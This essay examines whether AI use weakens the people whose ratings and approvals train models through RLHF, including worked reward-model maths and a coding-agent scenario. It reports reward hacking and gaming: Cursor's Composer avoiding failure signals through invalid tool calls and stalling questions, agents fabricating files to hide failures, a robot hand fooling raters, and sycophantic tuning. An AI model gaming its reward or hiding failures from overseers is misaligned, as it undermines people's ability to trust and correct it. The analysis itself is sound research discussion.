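# Can human feedback still train AI systems well if AI use weakens the people who give it?

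## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will favour, and the developer adjusts the first model until the second predicts that people will favour its answers. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summaries of text. By 2022 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, was using it to make a general language model follow instructions. The method suits tasks that have no answer key, such as writing poems, because most people can say which of two poems they like better even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one.

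In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long-term use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to check them, and that developers who train on the resulting approvals may get systems that win approval they don't deserve. Whether they are right depends partly on how developers turn judgements into numbers and how strongly training then optimises for those numbers.

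### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user pastes a cover letter into a chatbot and asks whether it is ready to send. The model writes two answers. Answer A points out that the second paragraph names the wrong employer. Answer B praises the letter and corrects a comma. A rater (anyone whose judgement of an AI output becomes training data) reads both and picks A. The developer stores the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. Many thousands of such records make up the preference data.

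*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole pipeline for InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. The team used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, then trained them. The contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the prompts came from other people, so the contractors often had to guess what the user had wanted. Two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time.

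The next step is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the expression on the right is the logistic function of their difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. (The match between the 73% here and the contractors' rate of agreement is a coincidence.) To fit the reward model, the training procedure adjusts it slightly for each stored record so that the formula gives a higher probability to the rater's choice. If 73 raters in 100 choose A over B, the difference between the two rewards should settle near 1.

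Only the gaps between rewards affect the probabilities, since adding ten to every reward changes none of them. A gap measures how consistently raters choose one answer over another, not how much better the answer is. A trivial improvement that everybody notices produces a large gap. If half the raters don't notice that the letter names the wrong employer and choose at random, or prefer that answer because they like the praise, the gap can shrink to nothing, although sending the letter would be a disaster for the applicant. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF lists what the single number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

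Reward models generalise somewhat beyond the people who supplied the data. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the unseen contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training set.

In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reward models are imperfect, and a language model that chases the score without restraint can drift into answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write out the ideal solution to this trade-off:

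$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The trained model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(β × reward) and divided by a constant Z, which makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. β is the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the model towards high-reward answers. At β = 0, training leaves the model unchanged. (Ouyang and colleagues use the same letter for the strength of the penalty, so in their paper a large β means weak pressure.) Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

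In the cover letter example, the starting model might catch the wrong employer in one answer out of ten and praise the letter in the other nine. If the reward for catching the mistake is higher by 1, the trained model catches it 23% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 3 and 94% at β = 5. Training of this kind can therefore turn a rare answer into the usual one, but under the formula it can't produce an answer that the starting model gave zero probability.

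A developer can also apply the reward without retraining the model. The model writes N answers to each prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. Increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β.

### Where the judgements come from

Paid comparisons are the oldest source of human feedback for language models and still a central one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the data for the most popular models. He says a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and he expects the developer to throw out a good part of the early batches. Developers have some control over raters they pay, because they can screen them, write them instructions and answer their questions. Ouyang and colleagues did all three for InstructGPT. They trained the model on their contractors'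 comparisons and also used contractors' preferences as the main measure of its quality. As a partial check, a separate group of contractors who had supplied no training data also judged the results, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

Ordinary users also supply judgements, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and similar reactions. These approval signals are looser than comparisons because the user sees one answer and indicates only whether they liked it. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) that it uses thumbs feedback to teach its models to apply its guidelines on behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that April to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, included thumbs data as an additional reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had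 become too eager to please. The company also counts thumbs when it tests a new version on a small group of users before release, so thumbs feedback helped both to train the update and to clear it for launch.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed case from Meta, whose chatbot lets people attach a heart emoji to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team assembled a million examples, oversampling replies with hearts so that they made up 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the chance that an answer would receive a heart. They combined its score with two others, one for helpfulness, trained on paid annotators' comparisons, and one for safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version that gave them none.

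Other companies disclose less about how they use such clicks. Many chatbots occasionally show users two answers side by side and ask them to choose one. Lambert notes that some developers train on these choices, while others use them only to compare models.

The newest source is people's approval of what AI agents do. An agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands on a user's computer. A programmer may approve work the agent has produced, or may allow the agent to take its next step. The public evidence on these two kinds of approval is very different.

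At least one company does use people's acceptance of AI work as a training signal. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain how accepted and rejected suggestions become the reward without a comparison in between. In the simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is above zero exactly when p exceeds 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call the approach unusual because most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay raters.

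Cursor has since extended it to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version, turns users' responses into reward signals and retrains. The paper does not give the full reward. It reports two figures that sound like rewards, the share of the agent's edits that stay in the code and the share of users who send a dissatisfied follow-up, as results of a test comparing versions.

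GitHub, the Microsoft-owned company behind the coding assistant Copilot, announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train models on data from individual subscribers who had not opted out. The data may include the outputs they accept or modify and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub did not specify whether it would reward a model for producing code that users accept or train it to imitate the accepted code.

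Users' approvals of an AI agent's actions seem to show the clearest signs of fatigue, but they are also the kind of feedback with the least evidence that anyone trains on it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has by default asked users before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless. Anthropic offers the figure as evidence that manual review can become a habit, which concerns oversight rather than training. A separate Anthropic engineering post describes feedback from staff and outside users as a guide to improving Claude Code, but it doesn't present permission clicks as a reward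 either. Mitchell and colleagues write that developers often evaluate deployed agents by completed tasks and user disapproval, but they describe an effect on training only "if such approvals are treated as evidence of success".

### Approval and quality

No one records whether an answer was good at any stage of this pipeline. A hurried rater who skims the cover letter and picks the answer that praises it leaves the same form of record as a careful rater, and the fitting treats the two alike. If most raters skim, the reward may be 1 higher for the praise than for the answer that catches the wrong employer. Under the reweighting formula, the share of the model's answers that catch the error then falls from 10% to about 4% at β = 1, and to well under 1% at β = 3.

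Even a careful choice between answers gives limited information because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The choice also depends on what the developer asked for. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, since those were what the team really cared about. They describe the outcome as alignment to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers.

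The gap can be wider with users' reactions. Han and colleagues found that people seldom reward a refusal, even a correct one, so their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores. When they optimised too strongly for the heart score, the model began ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model had correctly learned that people tend to leave hearts at the end of a warm conversation, but this had little to do with whether the reply was useful.

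Developers can avoid human ratings for some tasks by having another AI model do the judging (AI feedback) or by computing the reward with a check such as a unit test (a verifiable reward). Shapira and colleagues point out that a unit test that rewards broken code is badly written, whereas a reward model that favours agreement with the user may have no bug and may accurately reflect raters who favour agreement.

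This fault is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. For example, if a user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia asks for a weekend plan "in the capital", a sycophantic chatbot would plan two days in Sydney without mentioning that the capital is Canberra.

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that one should have rejected. Someone who sends out an AI-drafted invitation with the wrong date, when the right date is in their own diary, has over-relied. Even an expert can do this when tired, and may judge well again after a night's sleep. Deskilling is slower, and rest doesn't reverse it. It means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. For example, a driver who has followed satellite navigation for years may no longer be able to cross town without it.

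Either failing can put mistakes into preference data, and their effect depends on whether they are random or systematic. A rater who occasionally clicks the wrong answer by accident makes random errors, which favour no particular kind of answer but make the reward noisier. A rater who picks the longer answer whenever they are unsure makes systematic errors. These bias the reward towards length, and training then pushes the model towards longer answers.

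## The view that weakened raters corrupt the reward

Mitchell and colleagues think that tired supervisors of AI agents are prone to a systematic error, approving work because it reads well. An alert supervisor may study an agent's plan and reject it, while one who is tired or has spent hours passively watching the agent work may approve the same plan at once because the explanation is fluent. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training starts to favour whatever tired people approve. Mitchell and colleagues expect this to lead to confident summaries, less friction and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs discourage close reading, which makes later approvals even less reliable.

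The reward can become corrupted without any developer intending it. A company trying to build the most useful agent it can could measure usefulness by approvals because they are easy to count. The trouble starts when approval no longer indicates what the company wants, which is correct action that somebody has checked. At that point, Mitchell and colleagues write, the human rater "can become the exploitable part of the reward channel".

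This position paper draws on earlier research on automation and on how people use computers, and does not test the loop. It is mostly about helping people supervise agents and discusses the loop in only a few paragraphs. It describes the loop as "potential" in the caption of its diagram.

### Five premises

Mitchell and colleagues don't number their steps, but the full argument needs five premises:

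1. Using AI weakens people's judgement of AI outputs.
2. The people whose judgement has weakened supply the ratings or approvals that developers train on.
3. Their mistakes favour particular kinds of output, such as fluent or confident ones.
4. Training exploits those mistakes, so the model produces more of the favoured outputs.
5. Those outputs weaken people's judgement further.

Several conclusions that people might draw from the argument need only some of these.

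| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| People supervise AI agents less well than they otherwise would | 1 |
| The training data contain more mistakes | 1 and 2 |
| The reward is too high for some kinds of bad output | 1 to 3 |
| The trained model wins approval that it doesn't deserve | 1 to 4 |
| The problem feeds on itself from one round of training to the next | 1 to 5 |

A one-off corruption of the model therefore needs the first four premises. If people's judgement declined once and then held steady, training would adapt the model to the lower standard, and the model would get no worse after that. A self-reinforcing loop also requires the model's new outputs to weaken people's judgement again.

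A developer can end up with a flattering model even if AI use has weakened nobody, because rested and skilled raters have biases too. The first premise adds that AI use makes raters worse. People's judgement can also keep getting worse even if no model is trained on their approvals. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) describes a feedback loop in workplaces. As AI outputs come to look more authoritative, staff check them less. Managers see work flowing smoothly and raise quotas, which leaves staff less time to check. A company's reviewers could get steadily worse in this way while the reward stayed the same.

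### Six months with a coding agent

Suppose a programmer called Hanna maintains an online shop's billing software. In January she starts using a coding agent that writes a plan before each change and waits for her approval. One plan would merge two tables of customer records and delete the originals. Hanna opens the files, sees that one of the original tables holds the only record of partial refunds, and rejects the plan.

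By March the agent sends her forty plans a day, and most of them are fine. She still reads them properly in the morning, but by four o'clock she reads only the summary before she clicks. This is premise 1, that using the agent has made her a worse judge of its work, at least for part of the day.

Premise 2 holds if the company behind the agent collects her clicks, along with those of thousands of other programmers, and rewards the agent for each approval. The closest public case is still Cursor's Tab feature, which handles over 400 million requests a day.

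Premise 3 is about which plans Hanna approves. Some of the agent's risky plans are candid and name the dangerous step, while others are smooth and leave it out. In January, Hanna and her peers approve 90% of the candid plans, because a programmer who knows about a danger can usually deal with it. They approve only 60% of the smooth ones, because they open the files and find what is missing. Late on a March afternoon, their habits are different. They approve 95% of the smooth plans but only 70% of the candid ones, because a stated danger means extra work.

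For premise 4, suppose an approval earns 1 and a rejection earns 0, so the average reward for each kind of plan is its approval rate. The agent starts by writing candid and smooth plans equally often. Under the reweighting formula with β = 5, January's approvals would raise the share of candid plans from 50% to 82%, while using March's approvals instead would lower it from 50% to 22%.

This result depends more on which mistakes the programmers make than on how many. Suppose that tired programmers instead tossed a coin for half of the plans and judged the other half as well as they did in January. They would approve 70% of the candid plans and 55% of the smooth ones, and training would still raise the candid share, to 68%. If they approved every plan without looking, both kinds would earn the same reward and the candid share would stay at 50%. The harm that Mitchell and colleagues describe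 comes from people who still reject some plans, but reject the wrong ones. A very high approval rate alone is therefore weak evidence for their argument.

In April the company releases the retrained agent. Its plans are shorter and list fewer dangers, so Hanna reads them faster and seldom opens the refund code. In June the agent again proposes to delete the refund records. Hanna is well rested and reads the whole plan, but she sees nothing wrong with it because she no longer remembers where the shop keeps its refund records. This is premise 5. If the April version had left her judgement as it was in March, the company would have made its agent worse only once. Instead, it starts the next round of training with less reliable approvals.

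The agent in this story doesn't need to understand Hanna, because training alone makes the approved kind of plan more common. Mitchell and colleagues also consider a more worrying possibility, in which a model learns which failures people are likely to detect. An agent that could predict what an overseer won't inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly. They point to research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files.

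Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to exploit gaps in its reward during training, although tired users did not cause those gaps. Jackson and colleagues report that the company at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool such as the file reader. Composer then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never counted against it. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff caught this by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and changed the reward.

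Jackson and colleagues see real users as a safeguard because they are trying to get things done and so are "less forgiving" than a benchmark. On this view, each attempt to cheat the reward becomes, in effect, a bug report. That is reasonable when the cheating annoys people, but smooth plans please Hanna, and she can't report an omission she hasn't noticed. If AI use makes people more forgiving, this safeguard weakens as they use the product more.

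### Fatigue, overreliance and deskilling

Hanna's decline mixes three processes that run at different speeds.

Fatigue can set in within an hour. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* traces the research to radar and sonar operators in the Second World War, who could get worse at detecting enemy craft over a half-hour watch. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which target detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes of a monotonous task. In *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues (2022) describe early experiments in which people did mental work, mostly arithmetic, for four to eight hours. Their performance declined after 30 to 60 minutes and then settled at a low level.

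Rest reverses much of this, and even pauses of under three minutes typically improve performance. The size of the effect is harder to establish. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that the decline doesn't always appear and depends heavily on the task. Schumann and colleagues consider the theory and methods of rest-break research inadequate. Arithmetic and target-spotting are also quite different from reviewing a plan to change a billing system.

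A person can overrely on a system with a single click, but the habit builds up over a run of good results. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on the people who run automated industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. This can happen even when they aren't tired, because they have learned, mostly correctly, that the machine is right. A holiday would not change Hanna's mind about the agent, though a visible failure might. Bainbridge advised against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

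Deskilling is the slowest of the three. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated process may therefore have become an inexperienced one. Practice can restore the skill, and she suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. But she also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. A programmer whose first job comes with a coding agent may be in the same position as those later generations. Researchers have also begun to look for skill loss among doctors who work with AI.

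These speeds affect whether a loop can build up, because the damage to people's judgement has to last from one round of training to the next. Hanna's fatigue is gone by morning, so a loop that ran on fatigue alone would need each new version of the agent to tire or lull her earlier in the day than the last one did. Lost skill carries over, so each version meets a weaker reviewer and can weaken her further. Fatigue could also affect the agent within a day if training is as fast as Cursor's for Composer, which has a cycle of about five hours. An afternoon's careless clicks could then shape the version people use that evening. But rested users could push the next version back, which would make the agent erratic without making it steadily worse.

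People may also adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a long plan that is already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference between search engines and agents is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

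### From control rooms to reward models

The worry that automation weakens the people who oversee it is more than forty years old. Bainbridge noticed that engineers automate a plant because they regard its operators as unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody could automate. The operators must watch the machine and take over when it fails. A failure usually calls for unusual actions, so they need more skill than normal but have had little practice. Better automation gives them even less. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

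She also doubted that anyone could monitor the system properly. Even a highly motivated person can't stay visually attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less attention. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision and can judge only whether it looks acceptable.

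In an aside that comes close to premise 5, she wondered how much operators would learn about a plant from a display so well designed that they didn't have to think about it. An easily skimmed plan is this kind of display. But the control systems in her paper did not learn from their operators. An operator who missed a fault might damage the plant, but the mistake would not change how the automation behaved afterward.

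In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues divide the problems of training systems on human feedback (RLHF) into tractable ones, which developers could fix while still using RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would need some other method to solve fully. They class careless raters as a tractable problem. These raters run short of time or attention, and many are paid per example, which rewards cutting corners. Their mistakes can be correlated, and some pass the work to a chatbot. The paper treats the fact that people can be misled as a fundamental problem. A model that sounds confident when it is wrong may get a better rating, and training then rewards it for sounding confident.

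Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which a model exploited what raters failed to see. Researchers used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp an object in a three-dimensional environment, but the raters saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be in the right place, instead of moving towards the object. Casper and colleagues list this as a separate, tractable problem of missing information, but they add that lack of time or attention can hide information from a rater just as effectively. A programmer who doesn't open the files is in much the same position as the raters in this experiment.

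That remark makes Casper and colleagues' two lists harder to separate, and they admit the division isn't strict. Developers can address carelessness, but until they do, it also makes people easier to mislead. Casper and colleagues also expected companies to turn to free data from their users to save money.

By 2026 much of this was widely accepted. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls it a strong assumption of RLHF that raters recognise good performance when they see it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes positive human feedback as a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) had already mentioned that feedback loops might arise when the people who label training data outsource the work to AI models, or when their own use of AI influences them.

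Mitchell and colleagues (2026) join these strands by arguing that using AI tightens the limits on raters' time, attention and expertise, and that training then favours the outputs that tighten them. Casper and colleagues mostly take these limits as given and expect developers to work within them. Mitchell and colleagues also shift attention from hired raters to people who supervise agents as part of another job. The operators Bainbridge described were in a similar position, except that their machines were not retrained on their lapses.

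### Preference training as the answer

Some people expect preference training to solve the oversight problem, and the most optimistic hope alignment will improve until nobody needs to watch the agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that safety frameworks and regulations require human oversight now. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them.

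A more modest version, which is harder to dismiss, is that users can give a low rating to a summary that hides a danger, and training will then discourage summaries like it. Mitchell and colleagues object that this relies on raters' preferences, which they think are a poor proxy for the quality of their oversight. The correction would work only if Hanna disliked the smooth plans because they make her careless. She likes them because they save her time, so the company learns from her high ratings only that the plans pleased her.

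Mitchell and colleagues offer thin evidence on this point. They state without qualification that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when these encourage overreliance, citing 2021 work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on AI-assisted decisions. Earlier, they cite the same work more cautiously, as "initial evidence" that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Their prediction that training on weakened raters would produce systems that undermine their own oversight goes well beyond that evidence. They would still accept preference training as part of an oversight system, provided that developers audit approvals against an independent measure of how well people are checking.

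The last reply from supporters of this view is that developers are replacing human ratings with AI feedback, so human judgement has less chance to correct mistakes. That also limits their argument, because weakened raters can do less harm to a model if its developer relies less on their ratings.

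## The view that rating errors average out or can be corrected

Developers have always had careless raters, and many people who train reward models would agree that raters get tired but would not accept the conclusion Mitchell and colleagues draw from it. They can argue that most rating mistakes are random and cancel out over thousands of comparisons, and that developers can catch many of the others by testing raters, paying for careful work and throwing out unreliable labels. This reply mainly disputes premise 3, that raters' mistakes favour particular kinds of output. The evidence on it comes from mathematics, reward models and studies of raters, but none of it measures whether AI use caused the mistakes, so it has no bearing on premise 1.

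### Random errors leave the better answer ahead

An example with invented numbers shows why random errors do fairly little harm. A traveller asks a chatbot whether to pack a power bank in her checked suitcase. One answer says plainly and correctly that it has to go in her hand luggage. The other gives fluent, friendly but wrong advice on wrapping it for the hold. Careful raters choose the correct answer 73% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry formula its reward is 1 higher than the wrong answer's.

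Now suppose that some labels flip at random because raters misclick or stop reading. If careful raters choose the correct answer with probability p, and a share ε of the labels flip, the share of stored labels that favour the correct answer is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With p at 73% and ε at 20%, this comes to 64%, and the reward model learns a lead of about 0.57 instead of 1. The correct answer still leads, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. With a hundred such labels, the chance that most of them favour the wrong answer is well under 1%. Developers often collect only one label per pair, so the averaging happens across many similar pairs, as the reward model learns what the chosen answers have in common.

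The smaller lead means that more wrong answers remain after training. Suppose the starting model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. At β = 4, training on careful labels cuts this to about 0.5%, while training on the labels with random flips cuts it to about 2.5%. A developer could get back to 0.5% by raising β to 7, but that would also strengthen the effect of any other errors in the reward.

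If developers know how often labels flip, they can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO has a loss, a number that is high when the model disagrees with the stored label. The corrected loss subtracts some of the loss for the opposite label:

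$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this equals the loss the developer would have computed from labels without flips. In the power bank example, the same subtraction turns 64% back into 73%, since (64 − 20)/60 is 0.73. At ε = 50%, the denominator is zero, because the labels then contain no information. According to the guide, rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise. Other researchers have looked for losses that tolerate random flips. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) includes tests at flip rates of 10% to 40%.

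A little noise in the labels may even help. The reward modelling method in *PaTaRM* (2025) reached a higher peak score with 10% to 20% noise than with none, possibly because the noise kept the model from relying on superficial patterns. At 50% noise, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than chance.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the shrinking lead directly. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them, and trained two reward models of different sizes. The average gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the pairs were swapped for the smaller model and when 33% were swapped for the larger one. In the power bank example, the lead would halve at about 24%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher,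 barely moved. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of pairs swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

Wu treats the steady accuracy as a warning, because a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the damage. When Wu used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the picks got worse as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption they were no better than random ones. The scores the corrupted models gave their picks still rose with the number of answers to choose from. But accuracy can only hold steady if most pairs stay in the right order, as people who expect errors to average out would predict.

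These results depend on the errors being random, and researchers tend to assume that tired people make random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), for example, represents fatigue, misunderstanding and inattention by replacing some labels with ones drawn uniformly at random. Even its "systematic" noise moves a label one step up or down the scale with equal probability, so it favours neither answer. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it isn't evidence of how tired raters behave.

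### Testing, paying and filtering raters

Developers can reduce rating errors instead of relying on them to cancel out. OpenAI screened contractors for InstructGPT before hiring them, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys what companies can do after hiring. They can mix in questions with known answers, compare raters with one another or with an expert, return poor work with clearer instructions, and filter out labels that look wrong. These errors can be common. For example, the paper cites datasets in which more than 20% of preference labels are noisy.

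These tools suit tasks with right answers, such as labeling a photograph as a dog or a cat, better than tasks that depend on taste. A rater who disagrees with an expert about two poems hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore ask how a company could measure a rater's care without knowing the right answers. In their model, the rater judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. The company wants a high η but can't observe it.

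Checking a rater's work against an expert's is expensive. On three of the four public datasets examined, it would take 100 to 500 checked labels to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one with reasonable confidence, even under optimistic assumptions. Most pairs in those datasets are close, so careful raters often disagree with each other too. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert would have to check a few hundred of them, and the company might as well hire the expert to do the rating.

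The cheaper method is to show the rater some pairs twice. Someone who tosses a coin will match their first choice half the time. A careful rater will match it with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. The overall chance of a match is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

If δ is 10%, a rater who is always careful matches 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs matches 86% of the time. The company can estimate η by counting matches.

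The company can also tie raters' pay to their match rate. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the match rate. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe η directly. This loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay and 1/√(n log n) under the bonus, where n is the number of repeated pairs. Going from 100 repeated pairs to 400 would therefore cut the loss to about 25% of its former size under steadily rising pay and about 44% under the bonus. A bonus gives raters who are already well above the threshold little reason to take extra care.

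This scheme would work well against raters who choose at random, but it would fail against a rater who always picks the more fluent answer, because that rater would match on every repeated pair and collect the full payment. The scheme could encourage such habits, since a rule like "pick the longer one" produces perfect consistency with hardly any effort. Planted questions could catch these raters if some of the questions include a fluent wrong answer and the people who write them can still tell it is wrong.

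It also works only for raters the company pays. Hanna, the programmer with the coding agent, approves plans because she wants her billing software fixed. Nobody shows her the same plan twice, and she would probably stop using the product if they did.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined what filtering does to real ratings, using two public datasets in which the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. The typical rater scored more than half of the similar pairs they saw at least 15 points apart in one dataset, and about a third in the other.

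In the dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts on average about 13 points lower (out of 100) than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Supporters of filtering can take this as evidence that it makes a difference, but it did so here because the inconsistent raters erred in the same direction. If their scores had been scattered evenly around the same average as everyone else's, removing them would have changed few verdicts. The result also doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters were also scoring harm, and the result may not hold for comparisons between answers.

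Ghafouri and colleagues found no easy way to screen for inconsistency in advance. Raters' demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, and inconsistencies persisted among raters who had passed attention checks. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

A company might also hope that raters will notice their own mistakes if it asks them to explain their choices. Wu tested something close to this with 50 people recruited online, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. On four of the pairs, the next page displayed the answer they had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them why it was better. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. (Wu ran a related test on AI judges.)

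People had made their real choice before the swap, so this result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. It also doesn't show that they had no real preferences, since in about a third of the swapped trials their reasons still fitted the answer they had originally picked. In about a fifth, they praised features of the substitute. The page also hid the other answer, which professional rating tools often keep in view. But if people will defend a choice they didn't make, asking raters for written explanations is a poor way to catch careless clicks.

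### When the errors point the same way

The power bank example changes a good deal if some raters share a bias. Suppose a group of degraded raters judge mostly by fluency, so they give the correct answer a lead of −2 and choose it only 12% of the time. The other raters still choose it 73% of the time. The table shows the result for different shares of degraded raters, again assuming that 20% of answers are wrong at the start.

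| Share of raters who are degraded | Labels for the correct answer | Its lead in reward | Wrong answers after training, β = 4 | Wrong answers after training, β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 1.00 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 61% | 0.44 | 4% | 0.7% |
| 38% | 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 43% | −0.30 | 46% | 74% |

Once more than about 38% of raters are degraded, most labels favour the wrong answer. Collecting more labels then only makes the developer more certain of the wrong result. Stronger optimisation, which compensated for random errors, now makes the model worse.

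The usual correction also backfires. If half the raters are degraded and the developer assumes that 20% of labels have flipped at random, the correction lowers support for the correct answer from 43% to 38%. Training at β = 4 would then leave about 66% of answers wrong, compared with 46% without the correction. If half the raters instead chose at random, training would leave about 4% wrong, the same as when a fifth of raters prefer the fluent answer.

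The example also partly supports the optimistic view. With a fifth of the raters degraded, training still cuts wrong answers from 20% to 4%. A company with mostly sound raters would still improve its model a lot, though somewhat less than if all its raters were sound.

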